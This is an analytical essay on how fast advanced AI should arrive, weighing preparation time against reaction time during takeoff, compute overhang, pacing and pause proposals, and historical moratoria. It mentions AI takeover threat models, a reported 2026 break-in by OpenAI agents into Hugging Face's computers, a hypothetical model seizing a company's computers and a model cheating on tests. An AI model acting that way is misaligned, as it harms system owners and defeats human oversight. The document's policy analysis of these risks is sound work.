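# Time to prepare or time to react: valuing the pace at which advanced AI arrives

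## What is the difference between time to prepare and time to react?

In the debate over how fast advanced AI should arrive, the term means artificial intelligence that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 essay by chief executive Sam Altman, calls it artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Companies train and run their models on compute, which includes chips, data centres and electricity. Compute is scarce, so a company has to divide it between serving customers and building the next model, and the split strongly affects how fast AI advances. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sketches a company that puts 64% of its compute into research on stronger models and 19% into serving customers.

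Research on AI is itself intellectual work. Once AI can do most of it, each model can help to build a better one, and progress may speed up a great deal. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. A takeoff that lasts years counts as slow, and one that lasts weeks or months counts as fast. (Forecasters disagree about which to expect.)

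Writers differ somewhat on when takeoff starts and ends. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, treats takeoff as the period from when AI can do all of the coding to when it beats the best human experts at virtually every mental task. Altman has used the word more loosely, writing in a later essay that "the takeoff has started". *Thanks For the Memos*, a commentary on the essay, quotes that line with some alarm.

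Takeoff in the stricter sense may not be far off. METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, examined the pace of work inside the AI company Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on AI probably accounted for most of the difference.

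Preparation time is the time before takeoff begins, when nobody can test the systems that matter most because they do not exist yet. Reaction time falls within takeoff. It runs from the first systems or warnings from which people can learn something useful about the danger to the point of no return, after which nobody can stop or reverse a bad outcome. Most of this debate is about one such outcome, a takeover, in which AI systems hold so much power that people cannot get it back. Ordinary safety engineering relies heavily on studying accidents after they happen. The AI Futures Project points out that this method fails for a takeover, because people could not recover from the first one and use what they learned to prevent another.

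### Two paths that end in the same year

This table uses made-up numbers to show the tradeoff between the two kinds of time. Both paths reach the end of takeoff in year six.

| Path | Preparation time | Length of takeoff | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and slow | 2 years | 4 years | Year 6 |
| Late and fast | 5 years | 1 year | Year 6 |

The early path has three fewer years of preparation than the late path and three more years of takeoff. Since the totals are equal, the choice depends on *w*, the value of a year of takeoff relative to a year of preparation. The early path is worth 2 + 4*w* preparation years and the late path is worth 5 + *w*, so the early path is better whenever *w* is above 1.

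The equal totals are doing a lot of work in that result. Suppose that an early start also brings the end forward, to year five. The early path is then worth 2 + 3*w*, and it wins only if *w* is above 1.5. If the end comes forward to year four, *w* has to be above 3. People who would trade preparation for a longer takeoff therefore owe an answer to two questions: how much more a takeoff year is worth, and how many of the lost years actually come back. (The sum also treats every year of one kind as equal. A fifth year of preparation may well be worth less than a second.)

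Only the part of a takeoff between the first informative warning and the point of no return is time to react. Suppose the warning comes a quarter of the way through and the point of no return halfway. The early path's four-year takeoff then leaves one year to react, and the late path's one-year takeoff leaves three months. If the warning comes later, or people fail to recognise it, even a four-year takeoff can leave almost no time.

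If the late path kept its five years of preparation but had a four-year takeoff, it would end later, in year nine. It would then be better than the early path, with more preparation and an equally long takeoff. So a path has a start, a slope (how steeply capability climbs during takeoff) and an end, and a policy can target any of them. Changing one changes at least one other, since a later end with the same start means a gentler slope, and a later start with the same slope means a later end. It still matters a good deal which one a policy targets.

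The policies proposed in 2026 show the difference. Most are forms of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping progress.

- Larsen and Dean would cap the share of compute that companies spend on improving capabilities at 15% from January 2027. They estimate that this would put off the "intelligence explosion", the stretch in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. Its main effect is on the start.
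- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a speed limit in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one. That acts mostly on the slope.
- The AI Futures Project's plan for an international deal names an end date. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, it would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower development that outsiders can inspect.

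In a working paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) finds that the best course under many settings of his models is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly executed pause could do more harm than good.

One reader of an online essay defending early starts objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The objection has some merit. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the 60-to-90-day wait, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. In the model, the wait delayed full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, so the time between them grew by roughly one and a half to three months. This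 estimate is rough because it comes from subtracting medians of wide distributions. But a rule of this size seems to lengthen takeoff by months, while the gap between the two paths in the table is three years.

### What people can do with each

Before takeoff, people can work on theory, train researchers, pass laws, set up agencies and run experiments on weaker models. Kokotajlo's case for delay rests mostly on this kind of time. He told Axios that a later arrival gives society "more time to prepare and more time to solve the various problems". Some of the work is slow for reasons unrelated to AI. A government needs months or years to draft a law, pass it and hire people to enforce it.

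The usual objection to preparation is that people end up preparing for the wrong thing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, applies it to the 2023 calls for a pause. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world, and slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Amodei thinks that a year or two of extra time with current models, by contrast, could greatly reduce the risk. The bacteria comparison is fair for laboratory work, but it applies much less to laws, agencies and trained staff, which can be prepared without a powerful model to study. It also implies that preparation time becomes more valuable as the weaker models come to resemble the dangerous ones, so the line between time to prepare and time to react is less sharp than it looks in a table.

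During takeoff, the critical systems or close relatives of them already exist. *Slowing AI*, a short post on "crunch time", lists what changes near the end. Stronger models can help with safety research. Researchers can see what the critical systems look like and stop working on the wrong problems. Governments and companies are more alert. Once a particular model exists, a company can also pay its "alignment tax", the extra cost and delay of making that model safe. The post also lists drawbacks, including a more crowded field and a world that may be changing too fast to follow.

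Visible events also move people more than forecasts usually do. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei gives the break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The other is how fast AI had begun to improve AI.

Time during takeoff carries a risk that preparation time mostly doesn't, because the dangerous systems are running while people learn about them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes this risk in an economic model of a single AI company. When the company moves compute from capability research to safety research, safety knowledge has longer to grow before each new level of capability arrives, but the company also spends longer exposed to the risk at each level. A slow takeoff is safer only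 if the knowledge grows quickly enough to outweigh the longer exposure.

### Learning whether and learning how

Both camps say they want time to learn, but they often mean different things by it. They may want to learn whether a system is dangerous or how to make it safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, separates the two in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. "Risk evaluation" is the ability to track and forecast the risk of a given step in AI development, and "safety progress" is the ability to take such steps safely. Carlsmith adds "capability restraint", the ability to slow or steer development when safety requires it.

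A small example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a company's next model would seize control of the company's computers for good. A perfect test would tell the company which case it faces. If the company holds the model back after a bad result, the risk falls from 25% to zero. If the company goes ahead regardless, perhaps because a rival is close behind, the risk stays at 25% and the test has bought nothing. Now suppose that researchers instead find a training method that removes half the danger. The risk falls to 12.5%, and the company never has to find out whether its model was one of the bad ones. (It does have to use the method, and pay for it.)

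So learning whether has value only when it can change a decision. The answer has to come before the point of no return, and somebody has to be able and willing to act on it, which takes restraint. Learning how lowers the danger directly, and the knowledge carries over to later models. Safety research works this way in Gan's model, adding to a stock of knowledge that lowers the risk at later stages. One experiment can serve both purposes. If researchers catch a model cheating on a test, they get both a warning and an example to study.

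The two kinds of learning support different policies. When Amodei asks for an extra year or two so that companies can advance alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), he wants time to learn how. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts more weight on learning whether, and thinks the case is especially strong for "building the brakes", so that people can slow down if stronger evidence of danger turns up. Having the option to slow down is valuable even if nobody uses it, while extra research time is valuable only if someone does the research.

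### Altman's four combinations

The best-known argument for starting early comes from Altman's 2023 essay. AGI could come soon or late, and the takeoff after it could be slow or fast, which makes four combinations. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI arrives soon and then improves gradually. The forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces the passage.

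Altman gave three reasons. Developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon. An early start would probably make takeoff slower because it would leave less of an overhang, meaning unused inputs, such as chips, that would allow a sudden jump in capability once someone used them. A slower takeoff would also give researchers more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and give society more time to adapt. This last reason is an argument for time to react, mainly because that time could be used to learn how to make AI safe.

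As a simple ranking, the claim looks odd, because a late start followed by an equally slow takeoff would give just as much time to react and more time to prepare. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an attempt by two outsiders to state OpenAI's case as strongly as they could, accepts that the late, slow path would be safer if it were available. It argues instead that a slow takeoff is more likely after an early start, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. The first claim determines how many of the years lost by starting early are regained during takeoff, and the second is the ratio *w* from the table. Altman's point about coordination could favour an early start by itself, but the paper mostly treats it as another way an early start could lead to a slow takeoff, since a few companies can agree to slow down more easily than many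 can.

Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported in September that both Altman and Amodei now wanted a slower pace. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman said that the cost would be worth it. This is less of a reversal than it may seem, because the 2023 essay already expected that developers would need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures", and a person can consistently favour both an early start and gradual progress.

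Whether an early start makes takeoff slower is a separate and disputed question. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, an analysis of which AI scenarios people can do most to influence, says takeoff will probably be slower if AI fully automates its own research only in the 2040s than if it does so soon.

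## Why might building AI sooner make its arrival more gradual?

On Altman's account, an early start slows takeoff because it leaves less of an overhang. The argument has four premises:

1. While people hold development back, unused inputs such as chips and research methods pile up.
2. When the restraint ends, developers use the stock quickly.
3. Rapid use shortens reaction time, because capabilities climb faster through the period in which people could still respond.
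4. The reaction time lost is worth more than the preparation time gained.

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourth premise, which people often leave unstated. A pause can cause a jump and still be worthwhile if the years it adds beforehand are worth more than the months it removes later.

In his 2023 essay, Altman gives the overhang only half a sentence and says more about why a gradual arrival matters. OpenAI hoped that releasing weaker systems first would lead to fewer "one shot to get it right" situations, in which nobody gets to correct a mistake. Altman also suggests that leading developers may at some point need to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. Such a limit would create its own overhang if chip factories kept running, so he can't have meant that all restraint backfires.

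Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a fuller case in a 2023 essay for an online debate on whether to pause AI. Most proposals at the time would have stopped companies from training larger models but left chip research alone, since chips have many other uses and governments would struggle to restrict them. Belrose assumed that the performance a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years. (Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, had estimated 2.46 years.) At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years, even with no progress in methods. A government that lifted the pause overnight would release all of that speedup at once.

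Belrose expected such a jump to be dangerous because safety work depends on feedback. Researchers watch what a model does, choose a correction and see whether it worked. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, they can also use a well-tested older model to help check the new one. A jump gives them less time for this and widens the gap between the model they trust and the one they have to check. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from fast takeoffs. Premise 4 follows fairly easily from this claim, but the claim is strong, and people who think a slow takeoff would also be very dangerous have less reason to accept it.

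Altman argued for starting early and Belrose argued against pausing, which are different policies. If a pause would create an overhang, that is a reason not to pause, but it doesn't follow that companies should go faster than they otherwise would. Going faster helps only if it uses up an existing overhang without creating a larger one.

### Chips, methods and copies

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures an overhang by how far leading developers could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. Chips, methods and copies of a finished model can each create an overhang, and a pause affects each differently.

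Chips can pile up physically, in data centres that developers may not use for large training runs. They can also pile up in a looser sense, when chips get better and cheaper but nobody has bought the new ones yet. A developer then still has to order, install and connect them before using them.

Methods pile up when researchers find better ways to train or use models but can't apply them at full scale. A cap on the largest training runs would leave people free to experiment on smaller ones. If a pause also stopped the research, known methods would not pile up, but easy discoveries would remain, and AI researchers could make many of them quickly once takeoff began. Carlsmith points out that methods are much harder to restrain than chips, because research is harder to monitor. Better methods also make any unrestrained chips more powerful.

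Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so when training ends, a company can use the same machines to run many copies of the finished model. If the model can do AI research, the company suddenly gains the equivalent of a large research staff. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post with a simple mathematical model, gives an example of how an early start might make this jump smaller. A company could build elaborate and very expensive software around a weaker model and get the equivalent of 10 AI researchers in 2029, instead of 10,000 in 2030. People could then study the first such systems while they were still too expensive to copy in bulk.

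The overhang in capacity to run AI agents may be growing faster than the others. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold worldwide in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If a cap on training didn't account for this growth, many more agents could run on the next model when it arrived.

### A three-year pause in numbers

The size of the jump after a pause depends on what continues during the pause. Suppose chips improve but nobody stockpiles them. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy about 3.3 times as much performance after three years (1.49³).

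OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that ordinary rate of growth, a 3.3-fold increase takes log 3.3 ÷ log 4 = 0.86 years, or about ten months. The table shows the same calculation for larger stocks.

| What continues during a three-year pause | Jump in compute | Ordinary growth it equals |
|---|---|---|
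| Chips improve, but nobody stockpiles them | 3.3-fold | 10 months |
| Companies keep buying chips at today's rate of spending | about 6-fold | 16 months |
| Chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 16-fold | 24 months |
| A company's stock keeps growing fourfold a year | 64-fold | 36 months |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's 90% range for the yearly improvement, 36% to 66%, gives 8 to 13 months for the first row. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a little faster than OpenAI's total compute. Using that rate would shorten the ten months to nine. The second row assumes that past sales also grew 2.5-fold a year and that no chips wear out.

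The top row supports premise 1 only weakly, because the growth that piles up over three years of waiting is less than one year of gradual growth. In the bottom row, the pause achieves no lasting delay, because three years of growth arrive together on the day it ends. That would strongly support premise 1, and also premise 3 if companies could use the chips immediately. None of the rows is evidence for premise 4.

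The leading companies cannot all achieve the 64-fold growth in the bottom row. The 2.5-fold figure for sales is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2024, so the world's stock is not growing fourfold a year. OpenAI could grow that fast partly by taking a larger share of the total, but to reach 64-fold after three years, it would have to roughly quadruple its share again.

Even 2.5-fold growth depends on someone continuing to pay for it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, with a factor of 1.35 from better chips and 1.65 from making more of them. A pause that removed the reason to expand production would shrink the second factor, but probably not eliminate it, because people would keep using existing models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. The middle rows seem most plausible for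 a pause that covers only training, which implies a jump worth between one and two years of growth.

Much larger numbers come from multiplying different kinds of overhang together. One participant in the 2023 debate multiplied 64 for chips, 64 for methods and 8 for higher spending, and got a jump of about 32,000-fold after three years. The chip figure assumed a new generation every year, each four times better than the last. With Epoch AI's 3.3-fold in its place, the product drops to about 1,700. That is still enormous, and almost all of it now comes from methods and spending, where the participant was mostly guessing. (How fast methods really improve, and whether paused technologies have caught up like this before, are questions for historical evidence.)

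### Is the overhang larger early or late?

An objection to Altman's claim is that if companies have so far used only a small part of the compute they could use, AI built soon would arrive with a large overhang already in place.

The figures for 2026 support this. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit). The world total had passed 15 million by around then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so these developers had less than half. Single training runs use far less. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy Anthropic's entire end-of-2025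 fleet for two or three days. A three-month run on the same fleet could be more than 35 times as large.

Those chips serve customers and run the many experiments that come before a final training run, and a larger final run would not necessarily produce a proportionately better model. But a company that had just built an AI researcher could move many of the chips to AI research within days. This is already an overhang by AI Impacts' definition.

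Altman may have been using another sense of "compute overhang", meaning all the chips that would be available to a newly built AGI. That number rises every year, and after a ten-year delay, a system that would have needed a data centre might run on a small cluster or a laptop. In this sense, an early start leaves less of an overhang. Both senses are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about 2026.

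Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes two phases in the growth of training runs. In the "ramp-up" phase, training runs grow because chips improve and companies are willing to spend more. In the "ramped up" phase, the leading company already spends as much as it is willing to, so further growth comes almost entirely from better chips. A takeoff that began in this phase would have one less source of sudden growth. Faster progress now could therefore mean a slower takeoff later, provided spending reaches its limit before takeoff begins.

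That limit may be a few years away. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to take a much larger share of the world's compute, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so production could not speed up much further without dramatic economic changes. On Gloor's reasoning, the gentlest time for takeoff to start is after companies reach that limit, rather than in 2026, when they are still approaching it.

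Building AI now also pays for future chip production, so an early start that uses up the current stock of chips may create a larger one later. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Spending on that scale lets chipmakers and power companies expand. Critics have argued that Altman's own efforts to raise chip production conflict with the 2023 essay.

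The backfire model was intended to show that investing early softens takeoff, but its results suggest nearly the opposite. In the model, capability is the sum of three logarithms, for investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each has a fixed limit, and its overhang is the room left to grow before reaching that limit. Takeoff begins when capability crosses a fixed threshold. A company can cross it with more money and cruder methods, or with less money and better methods, but it can't shrink all three overhangs at once. Any overhang left at the threshold is available for growth during takeoff.

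If companies use up the investment overhang three times as fast before takeoff, they cross the threshold earlier, with more room left to improve software. In the post's simplest version, this raises the top speed of takeoff only from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year. The post then includes the effect of running more copies of a model. A hundredfold increase in investment lets a company run ten times as many copies after training, which yields about three times as much research because of diminishing returns. With this effect included, the same change raises the top speed from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year.

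The post warns against taking its absolute numbers literally, and the direction of the effects is more useful. In the model, spending more makes takeoff earlier and steeper, while finding better methods can make it less steep. Pausing only the work on methods has a similar effect to extra spending, because AI then crosses the threshold through chips and money, with many software improvements still unused. The model therefore counts against Altman's plan and some pauses.

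An exception is when takeoff is far off, because companies would then have reached their spending limit anyway. Investing early gives them more time with capable models and leaves the top speed unchanged. A commenter also objected that the model treats the room for spending as fixed, although global spending on chips was making it double every couple of years. The faster companies catch up with that growth, the less time the gap between their spending and the limit has to widen. This is a good objection and supports part of Altman's claim, but it assumes that a company's own orders add little to the global total.

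### Could developers use it quickly?

A large stock is harmless if nobody can use it suddenly. According to AI Impacts, a restriction on training can cause rapid progress later only if it ends abruptly or somebody evades it, and only if progress can then catch up most of the way to where it would have been.

A critic of the overhang argument disputed the second condition in an essay drafted in August 2023, arguing that a pause would lower demand for everything AI companies buy. Investors would put less into chips and data centres, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the remaining work also has to happen in order. A company has to build a supercomputer before it can train a model on it, and study one model before it designs the next.

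The critic added that the overhang does damage only if developers use it up much faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. If a jump is worth ten months of growth and developers need ten months to use it up, no reaction time is lost. If they need two, eight months of reaction time are lost. The backfire model lists 15 months for building a new supercomputer, so the smallest jump in the table would take longer than the same progress would have taken without a pause.

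Other participants replied that this argument assumes that AI companies are almost the only buyers of advanced chips. They argued that a cap on the largest training runs would leave in place the demand for chips to run existing models and do most other research, and would give smaller companies time to catch up with the leaders and race them when the cap ended. These replies have grown stronger since 2023 because enormous data centres now serve customers every day, so a company may not need to build anything before suddenly expanding its research. In the slower setting of Larsen and Dean's plan, their example company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. If the rule ended overnight, the company could more than triple its research compute by moving chips back.

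A government could reduce the danger by lifting a pause in steps, or by restricting chips as well as training. Kaplan describes a proposal close to the stepwise version from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would set limits based on pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training) and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. These limits would release an overhang a little at a time. But loss by itself would miss gains from later training, so capability could still jump between limits.

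Restricting chips addresses premise 1 directly. Chip production depends on a small number of companies and on factories that take years to build, so a delayed factory is hard to replace quickly. Belrose considered a gradual exit from a pause but doubted that it would solve the problem. Chips would still have improved during the pause, so developers would have faster hardware at each stage of the exit than they would have had without the pause. Governments might also write a rushed or haphazard schedule.

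The defenders also reply more broadly that a pause will not last. One critic of Belrose called this a straw man, because nobody was proposing to stop for a while and then remove every limit; the pause was supposed to hold until lasting international rules replaced it. Belrose answered that advocates could not assume those rules would arrive, and feared that a world government strong enough to enforce them could become a permanent tyranny. That fear seems too strong for an ordinary treaty with inspections, but the objection that the rules may never arrive is hard to dismiss.

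The same dispute continued in 2026. Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Leicht prefers pacing because it lets people keep adjusting the speed. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing to China. This plan aims for a gradual exit from the pause, though the speed would depend largely on how close China was.

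Evasion could also end a pause early. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum writer took Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ operations as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters. If strong models need so little compute, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train them.

### Six months now for three months later

Another participant in the 2023 debate argued that a six-month pause would give the world six more months at the present level of AI but three fewer at higher levels. Suppose that better chips and better methods each account for half of AI progress, and that a pause stops work on methods while chips improve as usual. After six months, better chips would allow three months' worth of AI progress, which developers would use all at once when the pause ended.

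A pause that adds six months of preparation but shortens takeoff by three months is worthwhile if *w*, the value of a year of takeoff relative to a year of preparation, is below 2. More generally, if a share *s* of ordinary progress continues to accumulate during a pause, the pause is worthwhile when *w* is below 1/*s*.

The share depends heavily on the design of the pause. The figures here assume that chips and methods matter equally and, as in the top row of the table, that chips improve but nobody stockpiles them. If work on methods stops, *s* is about 0.14. Gaining six months now then means losing less than one month later, and *w* would have to be about 7 before the pause did harm. If work on methods continues at full speed and developers can apply it all afterwards, *s* is about 0.64. Gaining six months now then means losing nearly four later, and the pause does harm once *w* is above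 roughly 1.6. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against a pause that leaves research alone than against one that covers it, though a pause that covers research is harder to carry out.

All of these calculations assume that the missing months would have fallen within takeoff. If a pause ends well before takeoff, the jump may skip only models slightly stronger than today's, and losing time with those does much less harm. Some concern is still warranted because, in the backfire model, takeoff would begin with more chips and less mature methods than it would have without the pause.

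The calculations also leave out the chance that takeoff would have begun during the pause. A three-year pause is far more valuable if takeoff was one year away than if it was twenty years away, because in the first case the pause may keep people from facing dangerous systems with almost no preparation.

People disagree most about *w*. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, calls racing ahead "suicidal" because researchers are too far from knowing how to align AI. If they need decades, a few more months of takeoff will not be enough, and *w* is low. Belrose expected safety research to stall without stronger models to study, which would make *w* high. The participant who proposed the exchange rate added that capabilities research sometimes teaches people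 about safety, so if they skip three months of it, they will know less when the dangerous systems arrive.

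## Do paused technologies catch up in a rush when work resumes?

A stock of unused inputs matters only if people use it quickly once a pause ends. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched the history of other technologies for cases where this had happened. He concluded in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that there were none.

He wanted a technology that had been progressing along a clear trend until something external, such as a war or a law, stopped it. An important input had to keep improving during the pause, as chips might during a pause in AI. When work resumed, progress had to run faster than before until it got back to the old trend. The external cause matters because a technology that stalls on its own difficulties and then recovers is a poor guide to what a government-imposed pause would do.

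Heninger looked through several hundred graphs from two collections. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most tracking a technology's cost and output over time, and AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden jumps in progress has 21 case studies. He also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and then fully allowed again.

The only case he found of an external pause followed by faster growth was the land speed record. John Cobb drove at about 370 mph in August 1939 and 394 mph in 1947. The record then changed little until 1963, when Craig Breedlove's jet-powered car reached about 407 mph. By the end of 1965 Breedlove had passed 600 mph, a gain of more than 190 mph in just over two years, compared with less than 40 mph over the previous twenty-four.

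The cause fits the overhang story well. The Second World War moved engineers and factories to military work, including developing jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. Even so, the record did not quite return to the trend of 1920 to 1940, and another long pause followed. Heninger adds that few people have an economic or military reason to build a record-setting car, and that with more at stake someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner. AI companies would not choose to leave a useful input idle for years, but a pause would force them to, and they would have plenty of money to use it quickly afterwards.

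Some other technologies also progressed slowly and then quickly, but not because work on them had been paused. Optical cables improved in generations, and the fourth came late and brought a large improvement because it needed three design changes at once. Progress in particle accelerators slowed whenever engineers had got most of what they could from a design, and sped up with the next one. Alcohol production was interrupted by a ban, which the United States imposed from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general improved, but Heninger found no data on production costs that span the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

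### How much weight can the "No" bear?

The several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most show technologies that never paused and so could not catch up afterward. Only technologies that stopped for an external reason while an input kept improving can test the question, and Heninger doesn't say how many did. With 300 such cases and no rush in any of them, one could be 95% confident that a rush follows fewer than 1% of pauses. With three cases and no rush, one could only rule out rates above 63%. (For *n* independent cases, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).) The true number of cases looks much closer to three than to 300.

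Most of the technologies in the survey also had no obvious input that kept improving despite the pause, as chips might during a pause in AI. The land speed record is the one clear exception, because engineers kept improving jet engines for aircraft, and it is also the only case with a rush. The survey is therefore weaker evidence about AI than the "No" suggests. But Heninger points out that record-breaking cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, whereas a pause in AI would cut demand for advanced chips and so slow their improvement.

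He has other explanations for the shortage of examples. Governments find it easier to add rules than to repeal them, so few bans end completely, and some of the investors and talented people a ban drives away never return. Both explanations apply better to a ban lasting many years than to a pause lasting months with a published end date.

Heninger also observes that people don't expect overhangs in other technologies. American nuclear reactors were getting cheaper quickly in the 1960s, before safety rules became stricter. If that trend had continued, building one would now cost about a millionth of what it does, but advocates of deregulation hope only for a tenfold fall, back to 1960s prices. One reader objected that better reactor designs have accumulated, and that the industry could grow fast once it had rebuilt its workforce and factories. That seems right for nuclear power, but a pause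 in AI that let companies keep serving customers would leave most of the staff and data centres in place.

In later discussion, another reader proposed the interwar US Navy as an example. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty restricted battleships until the end of 1936, and aircraft improved greatly in the meantime. The reader counted seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier at the start of the war. If each escort carrier counts as 0.3 of a large one, the fleet grew from the equivalent of 7.3 large carriers to 61.2, or 8.4-fold, in about four years.

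Heninger found total tonnage figures that seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy, perhaps for Italy's, and for no other great power. A naval history writer then convinced him that the figures were unreliable, because they mixed warships with support ships and seemed wrong by a factor of ten in places. It is also doubtful that the treaty caused any overhang, since it lapsed five years before Pearl Harbor and the great surge in building came with the war. The case is still a useful warning that if a pause in AI collapsed because two countries had started to race, the effort afterwards might look more like wartime shipbuilding than like the end of Prohibition.

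### Two moratoria on research

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The last Soviet test before the halt was on 3 November. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Published counts differ by a few tests, but the usual figures for the two largest programmes are these:

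| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |

The Soviet Union carried out all 59 of its 1961 nuclear tests in about nine weeks. One of them, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons and was the largest explosion people have ever set off.

Whether the two countries caught up depends on which year is used as the baseline. At the 1958 rate, they would have carried out about 296 tests between January 1959 and August 1961. In the next sixteen months they carried out 244, which was 96 more than the 1958 rate would have given, so they made up about a third of the loss. But 1958 was unusual because both sides hurried to test before the halt. At the 1957 rate, they lost only 128 tests and more than made up for them with 180 extra. Testing in those sixteen months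 ran at between 1.6 and 3.8 times its old rate, depending on the baseline.

Untested designs had piled up because the weapons laboratories kept their staff through the halt and went on designing warheads, including warheads for new missiles. The rush began at once because Soviet leaders had told their scientists in July 1961 to prepare for tests. The United States had prepared less and ran only underground tests until April 1962. Some of the burst did not come from the backlog, however. Soviet designers built the 50-megaton bomb in the four months after the July order. The Berlin crisis and the prospect of a test ban treaty, which the three countries signed in August 1963, also gave both sides reasons to hurry. A count of tests measures activity, which can rebound much faster than the quality of the weapons.

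The halt in recombinant DNA research ended very differently. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In July 1974, when the basic method was about a year old, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to halt experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments with DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The halt was voluntary and covered only these experiments, although AI Impacts describes it as a ban on all work with recombinant DNA. It ended after seven months, in February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk.

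Very little delayed work had built up, because biologists had carried on with the experiments that the letter left alone, and seven months is not long in a field that young. When they resumed the paused experiments, they also had to meet new safety requirements, which the US government turned into formal guidelines in 1976. Genetic engineering grew quickly later in the decade, and by 1978 scientists had bacteria making human insulin. But by then they also had much better ways to read DNA, and there is no obvious link between the growth and the pause. AI Impacts notes that the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974.

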